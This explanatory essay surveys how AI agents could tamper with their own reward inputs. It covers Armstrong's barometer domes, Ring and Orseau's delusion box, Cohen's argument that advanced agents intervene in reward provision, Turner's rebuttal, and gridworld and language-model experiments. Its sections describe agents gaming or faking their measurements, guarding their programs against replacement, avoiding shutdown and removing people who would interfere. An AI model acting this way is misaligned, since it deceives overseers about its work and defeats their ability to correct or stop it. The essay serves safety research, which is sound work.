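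Adding strawberries and forcing readings both roughly double the number of "yes" readings, so they are hard to tell apart in the output log. Wiping the lens reduces the number. An owner who judged the agent by this count would prefer forced readings to a clean lens. The next section discusses whether the agent would too.

To tell these actions apart, someone can intervene on the target by adding or removing a strawberry and checking whether the reading changes. With a clean lens, adding a strawberry raises the probability of a "yes" by 90 percentage points, from 5% to 95%. The increase is 20 points with the dirty lens, 42.5 points while the agent forces some of the readings, and zero if it forces all of them. When the agent supplies the strawberries itself, the increase is still 90 points, because the detector still responds as before to whether a strawberry is there.

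*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea for the input to the reward function, the program that computes the reward. It loosely defines the link between the features that matter for a task and this input by how an intervention on such a feature would affect the input. The link may vary within limits. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera would show of a strawberry on the table, and designers normally expect that. An agent tampers with the input if it pushes the link outside the intended range.

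What a sensor covers matters because even a working sensor can point the wrong way. Suppose a cleaning robot receives reward when its camera shows no dirt. The camera will sometimes face the wall as the robot looks around the room, which is harmless. But if the robot faces the wall all day, the pictures will be accurate, though they will show nothing about the floor.

Whether the agent touched the sensor is a poor test of whether it made the reading misleading. An agent may touch a lens only to wipe it clean, and it can mislead a camera with a photograph placed half a metre away. Everitt and colleagues point out that the photograph changes only the relation between the camera's image and the thing somebody wanted to know about. The camera's relation to the world as a whole stays the same, because it still shows whatever is in front of it. To model this, they use a grid in which an agent is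 supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area and sees only the tiles next to it. It can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens, by stepping on a special tile. The fakes move with the agent, and it gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them before walking to the goal area.

Many organisms act to get better readings. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) gives the example of bacteria that have to swim to find out whether the concentration of a chemical rises or falls. Some actions improve one channel but add noise to another. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes African fish that emit short electric pulses and sense nearby objects by how the objects distort the pulses. The same pulses are noise when the fish tries to detect the pulses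 of other fish, so its nervous system has to treat them differently in the two pathways.

### Subtracting the agent's own effects

A moving agent constantly changes its own readings without trying to. When a robot turns its camera to the right, the whole picture shifts to the left, and a room that turned left around a stationary robot would produce the same shift. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, the biologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) asked how animals tell such cases apart. They called sensory input that results from the animal's own action *reafference*, and input from other causes *exafference*. According to their *reafference principle*, the brain keeps a copy of each command to the muscles and uses this *efference copy* to cancel the reafference, leaving only the exafference.

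In the simplest case, the two kinds of input add up. Let w be the shift in the picture that the world causes, r the shift that the agent causes, and r̂ the agent's prediction of r. The agent observes w + r and subtracts its prediction, which gives

estimate of w = w + r − r̂ = w + (r − r̂)

The estimate is right exactly when the prediction is right, and any error in the prediction looks like a movement of the world.

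Suppose a robot's camera image shifts by 20 pixels for each degree the camera turns. The robot orders a turn of 10 degrees to the right and predicts that the image will shift 200 pixels to the left, written as −200.

| What happens | Observed shift | After subtracting −200 | What the robot concludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera turns, the scene is still | −200 | 0 | The scene is still |
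| The camera turns, the scene moves right by 30 | −170 | +30 | The scene moved right by 30 |
| The motor is jammed | 0 | +200 | The scene jumped to the right |
| Someone has fitted a lens that gives 25 pixels per degree | −250 | −50 | The scene moved left |
| Someone has mounted the camera upside down | +200 | +400 | The scene moved far to the right |

The last three conclusions are wrong because the robot's model of its own effect on the channel is wrong. *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control* (Hoffmann, 2018) describes a human counterpart to the jammed motor. The physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and asked them to look to the right. Their eyes didn't move, but they saw their surroundings jump to the right. Hoffmann also mentions patients with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that weakens feedback from the muscles. When they press a hand against a wall,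 they feel less resistance than the command should produce, and the wall seems to give way.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which the scene moved across its eyes. Flies normally turn with a moving scene to keep their view stable, yet this reflex doesn't stop them from turning voluntarily. Once the fly with the rotated head began a turn, it kept circling in the same direction. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, this suggested that the nervous system doesn't simply switch off the reflex during voluntary movement, because then rotating the head would have made no difference. The fly apparently expects a particular visual change, and with its head rotated, the efference copy added to the input instead of cancelling it. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* reports that the fly moved more or less normally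 in the dark.

The experiment isn't conclusive. Any control loop that corrects errors will make them larger if the sign of its feedback is reversed, and Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the fly's behaviour didn't require an efference copy. Later recordings from nerve cells provide better evidence. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, mention a single nerve cell in crickets that dampens the insect's hearing while it chirps. ("Corollary discharge" is the broader term for signals from the motor system that affect the senses.) In people, the brain responds less to their own voice while they speak than when they hear a recording later, but the difference disappears if experimenters distort the voice during speech. The brain therefore seems to predict how the voice will sound, not only that there will be a sound. People with schizophrenia show less of this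 dampening on average, which may help explain why some of them believe somebody else caused sensations they produced themselves.

Despite its name, the efference copy must be more than a copy of the motor command. As Hoffmann notes, a command to the eyes specifies contractions of at least three pairs of muscles, while the reafference is a shifting pattern on the retina, and muscle contractions can't be subtracted from a pattern of light. The animal therefore needs a model of its own channel to translate the command into its expected effect on the senses.

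In terms of probabilities, the agent needs an observation model that includes its action:

P(state | reading, action) = P(reading | state, action) × P(state | action) / P(reading | action)

Subtraction is a special case of this formula, for effects that add to the signal. The formula also covers an agent that knows it has forced the strawberry detector. P("yes" | state, action) is 1 with or without a strawberry, so the probability of a strawberry stays at 30%. A correct model keeps the agent from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it can't recover information the action destroyed. Similarly, if a robot shines a bright lamp into its own camera and the pixels reach 4,095, knowing the lamp's exact brightness doesn't help it recover the scene behind the glare.

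A single reading doesn't reveal a mistake in the model, because a jump of 200 pixels fits a jammed motor as well as a moving room. Repeated actions can reveal it. If the robot orders its camera to turn at random times and the room seems to jump at exactly those times, the most likely explanation is that the camera isn't turning as ordered. This assumes that nothing in the room responds to the robot, since a person who turned the table whenever the robot tried to move its camera could produce the same pattern.

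### Armstrong's barometers and the growing domes

AI researchers call some ways of interfering with a measurement *wireheading*. For people, the word means stimulating part of the brain artificially in place of having a genuine experience. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong asked what it should mean for an AI. He imagined a system that controls the weather and receives reward for increasing air pressure. It could

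1. rewrite its internal reward counter,
2. modify the wire that leads into the counter,
3. threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire,
4. take control of all the world's barometers and set them to high pressure,
5. build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air, or
6. fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong classes the first five as clear cases of wireheading, but not the last. His definition starts from an implicit goal G, which the designers may never have written down. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is supposed to measure G, and the channel no longer measures G afterwards. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. Barometers and the air around them are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere itself.

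Intervening on the target gives the same verdicts. A barometer inside a dome accurately measures the air around it, but its reading stays the same if the pressure outside falls. After the AI has filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the barometers still track atmospheric pressure, which really has risen. That outcome is terrible because people wanted pleasant weather and used air pressure as a stand-in for it. Armstrong therefore calls it a failure of alignment (the AI's behaviour doesn't match what people want) but not wireheading.

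He then lets the domes grow. A single dome around the whole planet wouldn't count as wireheading, and small domes can expand and merge until they form one, so there must be unclear cases in between. Suppose the domes raise the pressure inside by 100 hectopascals, about a tenth of normal pressure, and leave the air outside as it was. Every barometer then reads 100 hectopascals higher. The average surface pressure rises by 1 hectopascal if the domes cover 1% of the Earth, by 50 if they cover half, and by 100 if they cover all of it. The gap between the readings and the average shrinks steadily from 99 to 50 to 0, so there is no natural place to draw the line.

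One commenter objected that this isn't a real borderline problem, because a small change in an agent's goal can greatly change its best plan. The commenter saw no reasonably simple goal that would be best met by medium-sized domes, and thought an agent would build either tiny domes or one enormous one. This may well be true of many agents, which would make unclear cases rarer in practice than Armstrong's series suggests. But Armstrong was asking how to classify an action, and a medium-sized dome needs classifying even if few agents would build one. A simple goal can also lead to one. If a city has a thousand barometers and every dome needs its own expensive pump, an agent that wants high readings at low cost may cover the city with a single dome.

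A more serious difficulty is that a channel needn't be narrow. Suppose an AI is meant to make a country's people happier, and its reward is their average answer in a survey of the whole population. If it frightens everyone into answering "ten out of ten", it has manipulated as many people as it was supposed to help. Armstrong could reply that an answer on a form is still small compared with the life it describes. But then the size of the channel hardly matters, and this is wireheading because the answers no longer depend on how happy people are.

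Both tests require deciding what the measurement is for. *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI that receives reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks him into pressing it. This looks like wireheading if he was supposed to press the button only when the AI behaved well. But if he is a meddlesome inspector and the AI's owners just want him to press the button and leave, the same AI has done its job by tricking him.

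Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different division in a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*. He used *reward hacking* for every case where the observed reward differs from the true reward. An agent can cause this difference by *gaming* (exploiting a flaw in the process that computes the reward) or *tampering* (changing that process). It can tamper with the reward function, its observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide is gaming. Rewriting the counter is tampering, and so is threatening the people at the wire if they count as part of the process.

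This division describes some cases more clearly than Armstrong's does. He discusses an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. He has to argue that this probably isn't wireheading, because the world of the game isn't very rich and hitting targets is part of it. He thinks the same trick would look more like wireheading in a city-building game, where the score should reflect a wider range of achievements. For Everitt, both are gaming, because the program that counts the points works as written.

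But the division between gaming and tampering depends on what the process includes. If the process is only the barometers, the wire and the counter, then building domes around the barometers is gaming, because the AI hasn't changed any of those parts. If it also includes the air next to each barometer, the domes are tampering. Some exploits also belong to both categories. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent could use it to set its own score, which would be exploiting a flaw to change the process. Their paper first excludes gaming from reward tampering but later describes tampering with the reward function's input as "a specific variety of gaming".

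Another commenter asked why anyone needs to distinguish wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, and was told that different failures may need different remedies. The distinction also matters to people unconnected to the AI's reward. A meteorologist can still use the barometers to measure atmospheric pressure if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, but she needs new barometers if the AI puts the existing ones under domes.

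## Why an agent may prefer to change its inputs

Suppose an agent gets one point of reward for each "yes" from its strawberry detector. With a clean lens and no tampering, it would get about 320 points in 1,000 trials, but it could get 1,000 by forcing every reading to "yes". If it picks whatever brings the most points, and knows it can force readings with little effort, it will force them all. Everitt and colleagues describe tampering in such cases as an *instrumental goal*, something the agent pursues only as a means to more reward.

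Two theoretical papers argue that very capable agents would often prefer to change their inputs. The first assumes that an agent can control its inputs and examines which kinds of goal would lead it to do so. The second examines how an agent would come to aim at controlling its inputs when its designers wanted it to improve the world.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that runs any program the agent gives it. At each step the world sends out an observation oᵉ, the box applies the agent's program d to it, and the agent receives

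o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d passes every observation through unchanged. Each of the agent's actions combines a program for the box with an ordinary action in the world behind it. The box stands for any shortcut a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence likely.

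One paper compares four agents based on AIXI, an idealised agent that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. The agents differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximises | How it would program the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Replace the reward with 1, the maximum |
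| Goal-seeking | A single payoff for observing that it has reached its goal, worth more the sooner it comes | Show the observations that count as reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Show something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it has ruled out by some distant future step | Mostly let the observations through |

For the reward-seeking agent, there is a simple threshold. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. To make the case for the box as weak as possible, assume that trying to use a box that doesn't exist brings no reward at all, and that the agent would have received the maximum of 1 in that case if it hadn't tried. Then

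- using the box is worth at least P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P, and
- not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent will therefore use the box if P > 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. With r = 0.9, it has to be 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

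The agent may well use the box even when P is below the threshold, because the threshold rests on assumptions that are very unfavourable to using it. Suppose the agent expects 0.5 from ordinary behaviour, whether or not there is a box, and 0.3 from a failed attempt to use one. Using the box is then worth P + 0.3(1 − P), which is more than 0.5 when P is above about 29%.

The goal-seeking agent can have a much lower threshold. Ring and Orseau halve the value of the goal with every step the agent takes to reach it. If the agent can fake the right observations in k steps but needs l steps to reach the goal in the world, it will use the box when P > 2^(k − l). For example, if fetching a strawberry takes ten steps and faking the pictures takes three, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. If faking takes as long as fetching, the argument doesn't show that the agent would use the box.

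A prediction-seeking agent makes more mistakes in a complicated world. If the program that describes the world has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent will make roughly 1,000 wrong predictions while learning it. Once the agent thinks it more likely than not that a box exists, it can program the box to show the same picture forever and avoid most of those mistakes.

Controlling its inputs doesn't help the knowledge-seeking agent, since the box can only show what the agent has asked to see. Suppose the agent knows there is a box, and four worlds behind it are still possible. If it makes the box show a black picture, it will see black whichever of the four worlds it is in, so it can't rule any of them out. If it lets the observation through and sees a strawberry, it can rule out every world in which there would be none. The agent might still use the box sometimes, so Ring and Orseau claim only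 that it won't do so consistently. Their argument is about an agent that already knows the true world but still gets credit for ruling out the others, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent AI. That seems too optimistic. The agent can't satisfy its goal by deceiving itself, but the goal isn't much use to anyone else, because nothing in it would make the agent pick strawberries. The agent might also spend its time watching coin tosses. Its hypotheses are deterministic programs, so each toss rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses by weight, which is more than most useful observations do.

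Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can. No real computer could run any of the four agents. The results show which goals a delusion box would satisfy, but they don't show that a real machine would find a delusion box or that training would give it one of these goals.

### An agent with something to lose

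The reward-seeking agent only needs to replace the reward, so it can leave the rest of each observation alone and still see what is going on. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which come next in the table, have to replace their observations and so can no longer see what is going on. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason.

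This matters in the second model, where the world can change the agent's program. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to zero. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step by using the box, and the simpleton gets 0. Reward is therefore highest exactly when the original program is still running, so the best policy for getting reward is also the best for survival. An agent that was supposed to earn its reward by picking strawberries would protect its program instead.

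Ring and Orseau derive this only for an agent that already knows its environment, but they think a learning agent would come to behave the same way. They are less sure about the goal-seeking agent. It might make itself safe before it blinds itself with the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. If the world is dangerous enough, it might use the box at once. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because learning about threats means observing the world and making mistakes.

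An agent that cares about its survival can also stop learning. In another example, the world deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

### AIXI inside its own world

Even in the second model, only the text of the agent's program is part of the world, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs the program. More recent work tries to give AIXI a better understanding of its place in the world, which could affect whether it recognises that it can change its inputs.

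AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers all environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. If one AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions with the same programs that predict its percepts. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as choices made from outside the world, so it learns nothing about the world from the choices themselves. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the first assigns a 90% probability to the agent holding up a photograph while the second assigns 10%. After the agent holds up the photograph, joint AIXI raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, while ordinary AIXI leaves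 it at 50%. If the first hypothesis also describes a world with more strawberries, joint AIXI has a reason to hold up the photograph even though doing so creates no strawberries. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning *evidential* because it treats an action as evidence and not only as a cause.

They test joint AIXI's beliefs on a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with no other observation. Ordinary AIXI would learn this rule, but Wyeth and Hutter show that there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's predictions never settle on it. The sequence has to be uncomputable, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. If one rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it does eventually learn any environment without randomness. (They don't add up to 1 at first because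 some of the programs may stop producing output.)

The agent sets its own reward directly in this environment, which makes the environment a delusion box with no world behind it. An agent that never learned the rule would not notice that it controls its reward, but that would hardly make it safe, since an agent that can't learn such a simple rule would presumably miss other things too.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. The programs in its list can query an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will do. This makes the agent no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. An algorithm can approximate it with increasing accuracy, though the theory still assumes unlimited computing power. A related agent, *Self-AIXI*,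 is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

In an earlier and more extreme proposal, Orseau and Ring treat the agent as only some of the bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say this seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but assumes too little to be very useful.

Their paper is about prediction and doesn't discuss tampering with inputs. But joint AIXI, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI all still maximise reward, so understanding their own hardware better would not remove the incentive to tamper that Ring and Orseau describe, and might help them find a way to do it.

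### The magic box and the camera

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a goal that was already defined in terms of inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that has to work out its goal from its observations. They argue that such an agent can't tell "the message from the referent", meaning it can't tell whether the reward is about something in the world or about the sending of the reward.

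Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is always right, so the designers can't have chosen a bad measure. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward:

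state of the world → number on the box → camera → software → reward

An agent that tries to predict its reward could consider two models:

- *Distal model:* the reward is the number on the box.
- *Proximal model:* the reward is the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, so both models fit the past data equally well. More data of the same kind won't show which model is correct, just as more readings didn't show whether the thermometer was inverted.

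The agent can distinguish the distal model from the proximal model by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The software reads the paper and gives the agent a reward of 0.9, so the agent rejects the distal model.

Even a strong initial belief in the distal model doesn't last long. If the agent gives the model a probability of 99%, but thinks that under it this test would produce a reward of 0.9 only once in 1,000 times, by a fluke, then observing that reward lowers the probability to about 9%. Observing it again in a second test lowers the probability to about 0.01%.

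The reward is whatever reaches the agent at the end of the channel, so any intervention that separates two links will show that the reward follows the later one. If the test were repeated further along, by changing the signal on the cable, the camera model would fail too. Most of the argument doesn't depend on which late link the agent settles on.

However, the sheet of paper only shows that the number the agent *receives* isn't always the number on the box. The designers still want the number on the box to be high. An agent that allowed for faulty channels could conclude that the paper had blocked its camera, and go on caring about the box. But it would need a reason to prefer this explanation, and the theorem about corrupted reward channels implies that the rewards it receives can't provide one unless somebody restricts how the channel can fail.

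An interviewer suggested showing the agent such papers in training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message would also have to reach the agent somehow, such as through a button. The agent could then conclude that the reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. This makes the proximal model more complicated and so perhaps less plausible to the agent. Cohen said he would be interested in research on whether one could make the model so complicated that the agent never takes it seriously.

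### Six assumptions

Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview. The first four lead to the test with the paper.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds guessing what earns points and checking its guesses.
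2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects that ordinary progress in the field would produce agents that satisfy it.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.

The third assumption can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler model than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and decides whether I have won". Cohen thinks that such a program would spend no time on the second model. The program would also find it hard to test that model by moving pawns. But an agent that already needs to understand computers and cameras for its work needs little more to form the proximal model.

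These assumptions depend on each other, as a rough calculation shows. Let p be the agent's probability for the proximal model, g the extra reward per step it could get if that model is true, T the number of remaining steps and c the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile if

p × g × T > c

With p = 1%, g = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the agent needs more than 100 remaining steps. If p is one in a billion, it needs more than a billion. An agent that cares only about the next five rewards wouldn't run the test in either case. Cohen accepts that his argument doesn't apply to sufficiently short-sighted agents.

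The calculation leaves out the risk that people see the paper and switch the agent off. Suppose the agent currently gets 0.5 per step. It loses 0.5 for every remaining step if it is switched off, and gains an extra 0.5 for every remaining step if the proximal model is right. Both amounts grow equally with the number of remaining steps, so with p = 1%, the agent should refuse any test that has more than about a 1% chance of getting it switched off, however long it expects to run. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that gives up little expected reward. This seems plausible for an agent that works alone with a camera and some paper, but less so for one under close supervision.

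The last two assumptions concern what happens after the test:

5. If the agent has enough different actions available, some course of action probably exists that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game if winning is possible. The opponents here are the people who would try to stop it.

When an interviewer suggested that the agent could just seal itself in and hold up papers, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that is already 99.9999% sure of getting the maximum reward for the next million years can still increase that to 99.99999%, and it will use whatever resources this takes unless its designers have made it take resource use into account. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile.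 It glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera and might then eliminate anybody who could remove the photograph. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker behaves in much the same way, using its delusion box and guarding its program.

The same interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't take the easier route of changing a line of its own code. Cohen answered that setting a memory cell to the maximum doesn't help for long if people restart the computer the next day, so the agent would have to prevent that as well. He also thinks additional AI systems wouldn't be reliable guards, because they would have the same incentive to control their own rewards and could accept a share in the scheme.

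The fifth and sixth assumptions are much stronger than the others, and an agent can prefer false inputs without them. A household robot that can't defeat anyone may still falsify its input by holding up a piece of paper when nobody is watching. Cohen doubts that this behavior would lead to disaster with weaker agents, because people would shut them down if they did anything that looked bad.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

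Both arguments assume that the agent picks its actions to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this for the systems people actually train. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. He argues that training doesn't usually produce such agents.

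His argument starts from what a training algorithm does with a reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods he has in mind, the update after an action is

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in its network, R is the reward that followed, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. R affects how far the algorithm moves in that direction, but the agent doesn't have to observe R. Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

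Turner's main example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations that were active in the network when the robot picked up the rubbish, which were probably related to rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that it could press the button itself. It would have a reason to do so if it already wanted reward, but Turner argues that its training has given it other motives. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

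He also doubts that the agent would run the necessary experiment. There are theorems that guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The update rule shows why this matters. If the probability of pressing the button is one in a billion per episode, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the agent presses it even once in a million episodes. If it never does, training never strengthens that action with the reward it would have brought. (Other updates can still change its probability, because all actions share the same network.)

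Turner rejects the common reply that training will produce agents that want high reward because it selects for agents that get it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, Turner argues, but most people don't have that as their goal. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

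Turner concedes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless it has something like a constant reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no reason to think real training leads towards AIXI. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about methods like REINFORCE, in which the agent doesn't learn a separate model of the world to plan with. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but not to have it as their main motive.

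Even an agent with no interest in reward could have a reason to tamper with it. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope, who helped him develop the idea, as saying that an AI would probably want control over the button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. The robot that wants to put rubbish away might cut the wire to the button so that nobody could train it to do something else. This would disable the reward signal without increasing it.

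### Cohen's replies

When the interviewers raised Turner's essay, Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward" as well. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about what it should do. Any such observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. Cohen gave the example of an assistant that has learned to try to hear "perfect, that's great" from its user. It could do this by being helpful, or by controlling what its microphone picks up.

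He also asked whether an agent could become much better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He thought it would take very strong evidence to show this.

Cohen treats a chess program that "just wants to win" as one that is certain its reward comes from winning. On this view, the third assumption would fail for Turner's robot, because training has made it ignore every explanation of its reward except rubbish in the bin. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, but much depends on when the third assumption fails. Turner expects it to fail for most trained agents. Cohen expects it to fail mainly for agents with narrow tasks, because an agent that can't revise its beliefs about what earns reward will do badly in new situations.

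Cohen thinks evolution is a weak comparison because it is slow and unfinished. It can test a change only in real people, through the number of descendants they eventually have. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test an agent in simulated situations. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, he says, but such an algorithm could have simulated them before the first one opened. The same ability weakens Turner's point about exploration, because an agent that can predict what pressing a button does doesn't need to press it by accident first. But even if the agent predicts that pressing it would raise the reward, it would still need to want that.

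Part of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of agent. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) points out that some agents stop learning when their training ends and only choose actions after that, while others, like humans, keep learning as they act. A strawberry-picking robot that leaves the factory with a fixed program may receive no reward in the field, and so have no reward signal to increase, though it could still have learned to care about some other input. A robot that has to learn each customer's wishes from a rating at the end of the day is much closer to Cohen's agent, because it can't do its job without treating some input as information about its goal.

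Turner argued in a 2022 essay that an agent would learn to value things like clean floors before it had any thoughts about reward, so early training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. But a language model has read about rewards, and about AI systems that cheat to get them, before it receives its first reward. Turner noted in the essay that he had not yet analysed language models, and he has since accepted that his argument is weaker for them.

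## Experiments with agents that can alter their own measurements

Experiments can partly answer whether training leads an agent to interfere with its own reward, and the early ones were very simple. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game in which an agent moves around a small grid and waters tomatoes by walking onto their squares. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent gets reward for each tomato that looks watered. One square contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered.

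The target is the number of tomatoes that are actually watered, and the channel is the agent's view of the grid. Stepping into the bucket breaks the channel. The researchers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, based on the real state of the tomatoes. An agent that spends a whole 100-step episode in the bucket receives the maximum reward at each step, but a tomato that was wet at the start has only about a 5% chance of staying wet to the end.

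Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to alter their view instead of watering the tomatoes. The researchers' plots show a high reward with a low hidden score.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that the tomato-watering task can seem unfair, since the agent might not know that the bucket square isn't an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler. The agent could find out by stepping off the square. If a sprinkler had watered the tomatoes, nearly all of them would still be wet one step later, but if the bucket had only blocked the agent's view, the dry ones would reappear at once. However, the reward gives the agent no incentive to treat the two cases differently.

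The result doesn't show that an agent would find such a loophole in a larger world. Rainbow's moves were completely random at first, and on a small grid random moves soon lead into the bucket. Turner's robot, by contrast, might never press its own reward button.

### Language models on the same grid

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the game without training them on it. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves but didn't mention the goal or the reward, because the researchers didn't want the models to recognise the test and imitate safe behaviour.

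| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Best possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models received more reward than the real tomatoes justified, which is consistent with their having used the bucket. But a model that went straight to the bucket and stayed there would have received a reward close to 55, so none of them did this consistently. They may also have walked into it without knowing what it did. In a boat-racing game from the same collection, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so not knowing the goal can explain part of a low score.

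High scores need the same caution. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score in another of the games, where an agent should let itself be switched off. When Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had misidentified the square that switches it off as an item to collect.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The bucket is a special square that the designers added to the game. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where the agent can alter its feedback without a special square, because all the feedback passes through ordinary objects that the agent can push or throw.

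A typical *register*, the object that stores a number, consists of two blocks. The number is the distance between them along one axis. To send a new number, the system moves the second block to that distance from the first block's original position.

Suppose the first block is at 0 and the true reward is 3, so the system puts the second block at 3. If the agent pushes the second block to 8, it reads a reward of 8, but the next update moves the block back to match the true reward. If the agent instead pushes the first block to −5, the system doesn't correct for this, and every later reading is 5 too high. A true reward of 3, for example, reads as 8. The loose fibre at OPERA caused the same kind of error, a constant shift that lasted until somebody fixed it.

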